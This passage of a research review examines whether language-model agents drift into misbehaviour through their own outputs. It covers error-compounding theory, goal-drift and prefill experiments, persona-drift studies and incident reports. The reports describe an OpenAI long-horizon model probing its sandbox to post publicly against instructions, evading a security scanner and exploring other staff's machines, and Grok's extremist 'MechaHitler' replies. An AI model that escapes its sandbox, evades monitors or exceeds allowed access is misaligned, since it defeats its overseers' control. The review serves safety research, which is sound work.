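The growth becomes linear because ε is now the learner's error rate on situations that the learner itself reaches, so a mistake no longer takes the learner outside the range that ε describes. Ross and colleagues write *u* for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of the whole run is then at most *uT*ε. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 if *u* is 1, and 0.5 if *u* is 5.

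The gain depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the office agent pays the wrong supplier and the manager can reverse the payment the next morning, *u* is small. If the agent has rewritten the purchasing guidelines and forty people have been following them since, *u* is large, because the mistake would keep causing losses even if a perfect agent took over. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again. The new ε may also be higher than the old one, because the learner must handle a wider range of situations.

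The method takes a lot of work for agents with long memories. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to *T*. In each round, a person must review the agent's inbox and notes on, say, the sixtieth day and decide what it should have done. Each retrained version writes different notes, so the last version needs its own runs.

Testers can use the sampling half of the idea without the retraining by running the agent for as long as it will run in use and judging the whole run. The rule of three then applies to whole runs, and the result already includes any compounding within them. Three thousand clean ninety-day runs would show that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such runs go wrong. The test would require 270,000 days of simulated office work, with simulated suppliers and colleagues who have to react as real ones would.

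### A more optimistic result about compounding

Plain copying from recordings can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners trained, like language models, on the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action.

The older analysis multiplies by the task length *T* twice, because there are *T* chances to slip and each slip can spoil up to *T* steps. Foster and colleagues removed one of these factors by asking how likely the learner and the expert are to disagree *anywhere* in a run. The two act identically until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever is in control, and recordings of the expert are a fair sample for estimating it. This probability also shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs, however long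 those runs are.

Suppose a developer has enough recordings to reduce the relevant error to one in a thousand. In the older analysis, this is the error rate per step, and a run of 100 steps could average as many as ten mistakes. In the newer analysis, it is, up to a constant, the chance of any disagreement in the whole run, and the average is about 0.1 mistakes. The experiments fit the newer analysis. In a simulated walking task, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the task, and in an Atari game it shrank slightly. Simple text-generation experiments gave similar but less clear results.

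The result has conditions:

- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the task's length.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Without that, the quadratic cost remains and DAgger can still help.
- The family of models must contain one that matches the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues extend their guarantees to cases where none does, but they leave a thorough study of them to others.

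Errors therefore don't compound in every sequential task, and a drift argument that relied on the *T*² bound alone would be weak. But the theorem requires complete expert runs of the relevant length, and the office agent's developer is unlikely to have ninety days of recordings in which a flawless assistant works from the sort of notes the agent will write. The theorem also gives no assurance about what the learner does after it departs from the expert. It works by making departures rare, and among a million agents, rare departures still happen every day.

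### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use a small test to estimate what will happen at a much larger scale.

For every query in the test set, Jones and colleagues measure the chance of a bad response, which they call the query's elicitation probability. If a model refuses a harmful request 99 times in 100 and complies once, that request has an elicitation probability of about 1%. They measure it by sampling many replies or by calculating it from the model's output probabilities. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs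 and lows, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to fall on a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

The researchers compared the forecasts with the results of much larger samples. In tests of whether models would give instructions for making dangerous chemicals or biological substances, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off, though mostly for tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the normal distribution.

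Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, along with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere. They then measured how the same model answered the questions under those prompts. Using only small samples in which no prompt had led the model to prefer the misaligned answer, they estimated how many prompts in a larger set would do so. Their estimates were off by a factor of about 11 on average, and those of the simpler method by a factor of more than 10,000. They caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

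All these forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they did not study it. They hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, but note that people may change their queries in response to the model or use it in new settings.

Repeated sampling raises the chance of detecting the office agent's flaw from 3% to about 26%. The 3% figure is for 300,000 tests with one reply each. There is about a 26% chance that at least one of those tests includes a notes file with the fatal line, and a hundred replies to that file would almost certainly reveal the 10% failure rate. In the other 74% of cases, no test file contains the line, and the ten highest scores come from ordinary files that show no trace of the problem. Using the same 30 million replies on 30 million different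 files would raise the chance of detection to 95%, so repetition helps mainly when realistic inputs are scarcer than replies.

Even a perfect forecast would describe only the test distribution. It could show that one notes file in a million leads to a split bill one time in ten, but it could not account for the agent's own notes raising the share of such files to 1%. Jones and colleagues suggest also running the method on live traffic after release, where such shifts would affect it less.

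### Replaying an older model's conversations

In the replay method that OpenAI announced in June 2026, the new model writes only one reply in each past conversation. The older model wrote the earlier replies, and the user's messages were responses to that model. The inputs therefore include drift caused by the older model but none caused by the new one. Inputs caused by the new model appear only in its own conversations, which don't exist until after release. Williams and colleagues call the method a single-turn approximation that may miss how users and model adapt to each other, and say its forecasts hold only for the traffic they sampled. They also warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a replay of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement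 to targeted evaluations and red-teaming.

Tests of this kind are usually called *static*. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, uses the term for tests in which the model's response doesn't affect later turns. In an *interactive* test, the model's choices affect what it sees next. Recent benchmarks have compared the two, and the choice can change the result considerably. In *TurnFlow* (2026), models often did better or worse when they had to continue from the user's side of a conversation with another model. A replayed test therefore partly measures the model that produced the original conversation.

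When a developer tests a new model on an older model's conversations, the direction of the error may depend on how good the older model was. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tested models on their own conversation histories and on histories written by GPT-5.5. In one of the three task types compared, models from most families did better with the GPT-5.5 histories, apparently because their own earlier replies had filled the context with out-of-date information. A strong model's history can help by keeping the user's requirements in view, but a weaker model's history may reintroduce drift. Replaying a good older model's conversations could therefore give a cleaner result than the new model would get with its own history.

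*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a way to isolate part of this effect. It replays the user's messages from a finished conversation word for word and alters only the model's earlier turns, so any change in the final result comes from the model's own text. By design, it leaves out any change in how the user would have responded. All three benchmarks measure how well models complete tasks, so they show that a model's earlier text affects its task performance, but not whether that text brings out misaligned behaviour.

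Agents that use tools make replay harder, because the result of a command depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the record of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these aids. The record of the original session helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one. If the office agent writes to a supplier that no earlier agent contacted, the simulator has to make up the supplier's reply.

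## Do language models and agents drift into misbehaviour through their own outputs in experiments?

A direct test of the drift argument would start with a model that behaves well on fresh inputs, leave it running for a long time, and let its inputs change only through its own outputs and the responses to them. If the model later misbehaved, the researchers would need to compare it with a fresh copy doing the same work, because some agents misbehave straight away. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, gave 21 language model agents realistic scenarios that contained no harmful request, and found that misaligned actions were common across the models. In their example, an agent that summarises patient records for an overcrowded hospital sends a batch to an outside service because the staff are in a hurry, not because of anything it wrote earlier.

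Experimenters usually supply part of the drift themselves, such as the user's messages, pressure to change course or a complete history of bad conduct, rather than waiting for it to develop. A planted history can show how a model would respond if it reached that point, but not whether it would get there by itself.

### Long conversations

In a conversation, a model's reply partly shapes the user's next message, which then becomes input to the model. *The Assistant Axis* found that therapy-like talk and philosophical discussions about AI move models away from their default character, and it measured this shift in the models' internal activity. The researchers prompted three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, among them a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. They subtracted the average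 over all the characters from the activity of the model answering as itself. The result is a direction, and a model's position along it shows how close a reply is to the usual assistant character.

The experiment included 100 dialogues for each type of conversation and was repeated with three different models playing the user. All three target models drifted in the same two types of conversation, whichever model played the user.

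The researchers also tested what determined a model's position. The meaning of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. They concluded that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and much less on where the model was a turn earlier. In one dialogue, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it answered the user's first unethical questions every time. Several requests for ordinary explanations then brought it back to its normal range, and it refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

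If the model has little tendency to keep drifting on its own, the drift has to come through the user's messages. A lonely person who gets a warm and agreeable reply may write something more intimate next, and the model may then reply even more warmly. Some of the drift came from this exchange and some from the backstory and topic that the researchers gave each simulated user in advance, so the experiment can't show how much came from each.

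In a separate test, researchers gave a model a prompt to play a character and an unrelated question, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. The choice of character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. Because the prompt caused the whole shift, the test doesn't show how often models drift that far without such a prompt.

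The researchers also tried a way to limit drift, called activation capping. Whenever the model's position falls below a typical value as it writes, capping raises it to that value. They tested it on prompts designed to make a model adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked plainly. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

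Those were deliberate attacks. For drift that develops during a conversation, the evidence for capping comes from a few case studies. In one, Llama gradually took on the role of a distressed user's special companion and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on, the model recognised the signs of distress and suggested turning to other people. Because the user's messages were fixed, the replay could not show whether better replies would have calmed the conversation earlier. None of the three models was a frontier model, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that leading models now use.

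### Long tasks with a fixed goal

Agents often work for hours on one instruction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep following it as their own earlier actions fill the context. They placed four models in a simulated investment firm. A system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and the agent bought and sold shares each quarter. The researchers called departures from the goal "goal drift" and scored them from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those it made when nothing pushed it to depart from the goal.

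In one setting, messages from clients and news reports pushed the agent towards the opposite goal for 30 quarters. After it had started buying the wrong shares, it also received news that praised its strategy. The agent's purchases therefore affected its later input to a small extent, but the experimenters wrote the news. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. A more forceful prompt, telling the agent that this was its only goal, nearly removed the drift. The most effective pressure appealed to the models' training to be helpful, for instance by pointing out that higher profits would help pension funds. Because the experimenters planted the pressures, this setting gives little evidence about what an agent does when left alone.

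Another setting made more use of the agent's own record. Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the worse the agents were at returning. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after a temporary phase of 64 quarters, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (the word-fragments a model reads). In the hardest conditions, though, it was slightly slow to sell what it already held. When asked at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini named something close to the wrong one in a large majority of the runs that combined the goal switch with outside pressure.

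The agents wrote this history themselves, but they were following instructions. The researchers re-ran the temporary phase where necessary so that every agent ended it with more than 95% of its portfolio in profit-oriented shares. The result shows that an agent's past behaviour can outweigh its instructions, but not that an agent will depart from them unprompted.

Three further tests looked for the cause:

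- The researchers replaced the temporary phase with one long message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower for nearly all the models, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause.
- They replaced the agent's side of the history with meaningless sentences and kept the user's messages. Agents increasingly failed to act on their goal as the number of these examples grew, which suggests that they were copying the pattern in front of them.
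- They swapped histories. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, while Sonnet, continuing GPT-4o mini's, bought some wrong shares, which it had never done after its own.

Most of these differences fell short of statistical significance, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence for pattern-copying only suggestive. Pattern-copying resembles the car that keeps braking because it has just braked. They also advise against using their simulation to compare later models, because Sonnet's scores were already too good for it to measure.

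### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models and a scoring rule that let an agent recover fully after a lapse. They tested GPT-4o-mini alongside GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two with and without reasoning. Each experiment in the trading simulation had ten runs.

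| Test | Who wrote the history | Kept to the goal | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 quarters of outside pressure | The model itself | All the newer models | GPT-4o-mini |
| Ten more quarters after a drifting run of 30 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | The others to varying degrees, most clearly Qwen3-235B and Gemini without reasoning |
| Return to the main goal after 32 quarters on a temporary one | The model itself | Most newer models, with little drift | Qwen3-235B and both versions of Sonnet 4.5 |
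| The same return, taken over ten quarters late | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 | The others, mostly by keeping old shares |
| Goal reversed after 15 quarters | The model itself | GPT and Gemini models; Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

The first row is good evidence of stability. Under constant pressure and with 30 quarters of their own behaviour as input, the newer models did not drift, apart from minor fluctuations.

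The models resisted drift less when they took over from another agent. GPT-4o-mini produced its drift during a run, but the researchers had applied the pressure behind it and selected the run because it showed drift. Models that would not have started drifting themselves continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it fully. After the late return to the main goal, most models invested new money correctly and kept the old shares, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget.

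A company could easily reproduce this situation by running the office agent on a cheap model for three months, then switching to a better one and keeping the notes file. The better model might never have split a payment, but it now reads notes in which splitting is routine, and its developer's pre-release tests did not include those notes.

The goal reversal in the last row comes closest to confronting a model with its own misconduct. The researchers let a model trade for profit for 15 quarters, then edited the original system prompt, without telling the model, so that it appeared to have asked for lower emissions all along. The model's context then showed it violating its instructions for 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The models had written the record themselves, but they were obeying their instructions at the time, so the researchers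 had created the conflict. Menon and colleagues suspected that models might follow their own messages more readily than another's, but this test used only the model's own history and couldn't show whether they do.

Menon and colleagues also ran a short, direct test like one a developer might run before release. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, the next user message gave it the opposite one, and the researchers recorded which it followed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which had both done well in the long runs, followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it drifted in several of the other settings. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user, yet they had held up better than Qwen in some of the long runs. The researchers conclude that obedience to the system prompt in the short test is a poor predictor of resistance to drift.

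Goal drift is not always misalignment in the ordinary sense, because the scores measure departure from an instruction, and whether that is harmful depends on the instruction. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents running an emergency room to put insured patients first, then pressured them to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifted there would be doing what most doctors would want. The effect of an inherited history also varied greatly between the emergency room and the trading firm, so the size of the drift in either is a weak guide to other jobs.

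### Reading a record of bad conduct

In the trading experiments, the agents kept making the same kind of error. A more worrying possibility is that one kind of misconduct leads to others. Researchers first saw this, which they called emergent misalignment, when models retrained on a narrow set of bad examples gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. If bad examples in a model's context have the same effect without retraining, an agent's first lapse could make different kinds of lapses more likely. The office agent might split a bill in week five, read about it every morning after that, and as a result mislead an auditor in week nine.

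In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answers depend on the way bad examples are presented. They used eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, mostly about other topics. The wording of the advice stayed the same, but in one condition it appeared as sample answers by the assistant, with a space left for the next answer, and in the other it appeared as documents to consult. Another model graded the replies.

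Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies less than 1% of the time when shown documents. When shown sample answers instead, its rate was 30 percentage points higher if the advice concerned money and about 32 points higher if it concerned sports. The gap appeared in all ten sets of examples the researchers drew. After the reckless sample answers, the model told a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off existing friends and force themselves to adapt.

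The condition most relevant to self-induced drift placed the harmful answers in earlier assistant turns of a real multi-turn conversation, where a model's own past replies would be. When the final message asked an unrelated question neutrally, between 0% and 4.8% of replies were misaligned. When it also told the model to keep to the attitude and decision rule shown so far, the rate on Gemini rose by roughly 45 points. On Grok 4.1 it reached 35.2% after the financial advice and 19.0% after the sports advice. Grok stayed below 2% when the same text came from a tool, whereas Gemini followed it from either source. Telling a model to continue from safe advice of the same length produced no misaligned replies.

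Both bad content and an invitation to continue therefore had to be present. A notes file can supply both, because its purpose is to let the next instance carry on where the last one stopped. The risk would depend largely on how the office agent's software presents the file. A morning prompt that says "continue handling invoices as before" resembles the dangerous condition, while one that presents the notes as records to check resembles the harmless one. Liu and colleagues tried something similar with a system message that marked the planted block as untrusted evidence. In each of four tests, the rate fell from between 40% and 56% to zero out of 105 replies. They didn't test that defence against attacks designed to get around it.

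Several findings count against a runaway process. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. A set of smaller open models mostly refused or became incoherent, even after 128 examples. On Gemini, the financial advice had the strongest effect with two to eight examples, and the effect weakened in longer contexts because the model refused more often. If misconduct reinforced itself, more examples should have made it worse. The experimenters also supplied every example, and the models might never have written such advice themselves.

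### Do planted histories stand in for self-written ones?

Most experiments so far rely on prefilling, in which researchers insert text into a conversation as though the model had written it. A model that recognises that it didn't write the text may treat it differently from its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that happens.

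The researchers started with trivial preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions on which the model gave the same answer across seven wordings. They then inserted reasoning or replies that argued for the other option. When asked whether it had written the text, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertions in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on their position, and never denied writing text that it had written. Models also often returned to their usual choice, whether or not they recognised the insertion. Opus 4.5 did so in 48.6% of cases after inserted reasoning, and in about half of those it still claimed to have written the reasoning. Returning to the usual choice is a kind of self-correction, and it makes drift from a single stray statement less likely.

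Wang and colleagues then ran a test used in safety evaluations, which shows a model a history in which it has apparently begun some serious misconduct and checks whether it continues. After the model responded, they asked it whether the earlier messages were its own. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 said they were not.

This could mean that the model recognised the text as not its own. If so, the test may make the model look better than it is, since a model might stop sabotage that someone else began but continue its own. Or the model might deny any record of serious misconduct, even a genuine one, and so might also abandon misconduct it had begun itself. To tell these explanations apart, Wang and colleagues would have had to show the model misconduct it had really committed, but they had none because such behaviour is hard to draw out of current models.

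Their other results are inconclusive. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models claimed authorship of coding work more often when it had succeeded, which suggests that they judged partly by outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the coding work it saw, including most of its own successful attempts. Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in some transcripts, and removing the tags changed its answers considerably. When one reply in an ordinary conversation was replaced, several models could detect the replacement when asked, but almost none mentioned it when told to continue.

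A similar doubt applies to the trading experiments. If GPT-5.1 resisted GPT-4o-mini's record partly because the record didn't read like its own, it could be less resistant to a record it had written. In genuine drift, the model would have no foreign style to notice, and each step would be something it had found natural to write. Planted histories may therefore understate the risk from self-caused drift in models that are good at spotting insertions, and they overstate it when the model would never have committed the planted misconduct itself.

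### Memory that an agent builds for itself

The office agent's notes are one example of a wider class of designs in which an agent improves with use by storing experiences and sometimes by writing its own tools. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied such self-evolving agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to undesirable or harmful results. The agents' safety alignment degraded after they accumulated memory, and they introduced security weaknesses when they made and reused tools. These problems appeared even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

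This work concerns changes that agents make through their own activity, so it is more relevant to self-induced drift than the planted histories are. It is evidence that accumulated memory can weaken a model's safety training while the underlying model stays the same. That would make the third premise of the drift argument, that a system's own outputs move it towards bad inputs, plausible for agents with long memories. But the finding dates from 2025, and the trading experiments show that a newer generation of models can quickly lose a weakness under the original test conditions. The work also leaves open whether an ordinary office agent would degrade, and how fast.

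### Are the failures of long runs aimed at anything?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give reason to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that a drifting agent fails in a particular direction. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into bias and variance. Bias comes from making the same mistake consistently, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would, and variance comes from making different mistakes on different attempts. They call the share of the error due to variance incoherence.

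In tests on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice safety questions, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Even within a single task, attempts of above-median length were more incoherent than shorter ones, though they succeeded about as often. On an open-ended safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions but tended to make less coherent ones on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy.

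In one experiment, they trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In training, each model saw the correct position before every step. In testing, it worked from the position its own previous step had produced, like the sequence-predicting program that Ross and colleagues analysed. The researchers planted nothing in its input. For models of every size, incoherence rose as the steps went on. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

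If real agents behave like this, drift over long runs would mostly cause accidents and would rarely lead an agent to steadily pursue a bad aim. Copies of one agent would also go wrong in different ways. That weakens the earlier worry that a thousand copies could drift in the same direction, but it also makes the first failure less useful for predicting how the other 999 might fail.

High incoherence can't rule out misbehaviour that is rare and purposeful. For software repairs, Hägele and colleagues recorded which checks each attempt passed and took the squared distance from a perfect record. If an agent passes a particular check in a fraction *q* of its attempts, its average error on that check is 1 − *q*. The bias part is (1 − *q*)² and the variance part is *q*(1 − *q*), so the incoherence, which is the share due to variance, is *q*. A check that the agent always fails has an incoherence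 of zero, while one that it fails one time in ten has an incoherence of 90%. The office agent that splits a large bill on one morning in ten would also get 90%, although it splits the bill in the same competent way each time. This calculation does not explain away the effect of length, which appeared at similar success rates.

The comparison is also between separate attempts, whereas a company sees one long run. An agent might pick up a bad habit by chance in its second week and then copy it from its own record for the next ten weeks. Another instance of the agent might pick up a different habit, or none. The first company would see consistent misbehaviour, while a comparison across instances would show variance. The pattern-copying that Arike and colleagues suspected would produce this combination.

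Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, without affecting bias. They note that this is rarely possible for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

They also believe that their tasks had well-specified objectives, so a model trained to do well on them was learning the right thing. They worry that where training rewards something slightly different from what the designers want, this fixed error would come to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. The office agent that learned to keep its queue empty has this kind of error.

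## Have deployed systems drifted into misbehaviour that their tests missed?

Some deployed systems have misbehaved in ways that their developers' tests missed, as GPT-4o did when an update in April 2025 made it flatter its users. Failures caused by a system's own outputs returning as inputs are harder to find, because developers rarely publish the comparison with a fresh copy of the system that would show whether this was the cause. For three incidents from 2025 and 2026, though, developers or outside investigators have published enough about timing, causes and remedies to support a judgement.

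### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff soon observed failures that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two of them.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models were less persistent and had given up on posting.

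In the other case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then changed its approach to evade the scanner, and it openly stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning.

In both cases, the model's output became later input. The model's own attempt triggered the scanner's refusal, and its next attempt was a response to that refusal. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. Opus read the post, built on its method and gave credit. Nothing harmful came of this, but a post that OpenAI's model should never have made became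 input to another company's model through the public web.

Neither loop explains why the model broke the rules, and its persistence explains more. Suppose each attempt to get past an obstacle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and using a forbidden method. A model that gives up after three attempts will break the rules in about 3 runs in 10,000, which a modest test could easily miss. A model that makes a thousand attempts will break them in nearly one run in ten. The chance per attempt and the kind of input are the same in both cases, so a test can miss the failure without any drift if it allows fewer attempts than real use does.

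Another finding is closer to drift. OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and a model trained to remember them better stayed aligned for longer. On a long run, most of what the model reads is its own earlier work and the results of its own commands, so this self-made input may have crowded out the original instruction. The length of the run alone could also explain the forgetting. Arike and colleagues found that meaningless filler caused much less drift than an agent's own record, which favours the first explanation, but they tested much older models, and OpenAI gives no figures that would separate the two. Forgetting does not explain the scanner case, because the model had the restriction plainly in view when it set out to avoid it.

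OpenAI's staff noticed the failures because they had kept the deployment small and were monitoring it. The company gives no dates for the first failure or the pause, so it is hard to judge how quickly it responded. During the pause, it turned the observed failures into new evaluations and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. It also built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory rather than single actions, since steps that each look acceptable can still lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor can stop a session and ask the user to review it.

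OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had vanished and began exploring other machines. It also tried to explore some that belonged to other employees, but failed. OpenAI notes that a replay does not always reproduce the misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to chance.

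OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention since then. It published that statement on 20 July 2026, the same day its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

### Grok on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a shorter path from output back to input because it replies to people publicly on the social network X. Users can quote or answer each reply and show it to Grok again. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, wrote antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

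xAI blamed a software update. In its statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reprints, the company traced the behaviour to a change in code that ran before the language model and was independent of it. The change had brought deprecated code into use, meaning old code that developers are supposed to have stopped relying on. For 16 hours, this code let whatever people had already posted on X sway Grok's replies, even when the posts were extremist. xAI also held some of Grok's instructions at fault, among them one that began "You tell it like it is", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

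It is unclear what testing the update received. If xAI's account is right, even a thorough test of the model would have missed the fault, because the model had not changed. A test of the whole product on real posts could have found it without any drift, since the extremist posts were already on X when the update went live. Showing the updated bot a few hostile threads would probably have revealed the problem within an hour.

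Users noticed the problem first, and xAI that day thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping to identify it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported. Two months earlier, after an unauthorised change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had promised to monitor it constantly. According to PolitiFact, Grok's account disowned its earlier posts at around 6 p.m. Eastern time and announced at about 7 p.m. that xAI was removing them. xAI froze the account that evening, although people could still use the chatbot privately. The company apologised late on the Friday, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts, and by then it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

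In its reply at 6 p.m., Grok blamed "an earlier model iteration", but xAI later found that the model was not at fault. A chatbot's account of its own failure is poor evidence about the cause. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This is compatible with xAI's explanation, since code that gives users' posts more influence would make a bot easier to manipulate.

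In both explanations, the bad inputs were posts that people wrote, so neither requires the bot's own outputs to have contributed. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the case as an example of deployment-time spread, in which a character trait that first appeared by accident came to show up often. This could have happened if Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in one reply and users then quoted the reply, joked about it and asked Grok about it. The faulty code would have given those posts a strong influence on Grok's next replies, so the name would have appeared in more of them, giving users more to quote.

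This explanation would account for why Grok kept returning to one peculiar name instead of showing general hostility. But the name would also have recurred if many users had seen the joke and separately pressed Grok to repeat it. Telling the two explanations apart would require tracing the posts Grok was reading and counting how many were reacting to its own earlier replies. xAI removed the code, deleted posts and froze the account at nearly the same time, so the way the episode ended does not show which explanation is right.

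The update therefore caused the failure, and self-induced drift probably affected how far one form of it spread. The loop also depended on the update. Users had been quoting Grok's replies back to it long before 8 July, but the character took over only after the code gave those posts more weight.

### The message board in OpenAI's security tests

Redwood's researcher worries less about public posts than about instances of a model influencing one another inside a company, through shared code or because one instance continues a habit it finds in its context. On this account, a model could pass its tests honestly because its misaligned goals would arise only later, on inputs it met in deployment, and then spread. The researcher reviewed five developers' risk documents and found that only Anthropic's, for Claude Mythos, discussed this possibility. The researcher also thought it quite unlikely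 that current systems would spread a seriously hostile goal this way, because they are still poor at long-term planning and at hiding what they do.

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents influenced one another on a scale that nobody had planned. This happened during a test called ExploitGym, not in deployment. In the test, an agent must use a specified security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale with more safeguards.

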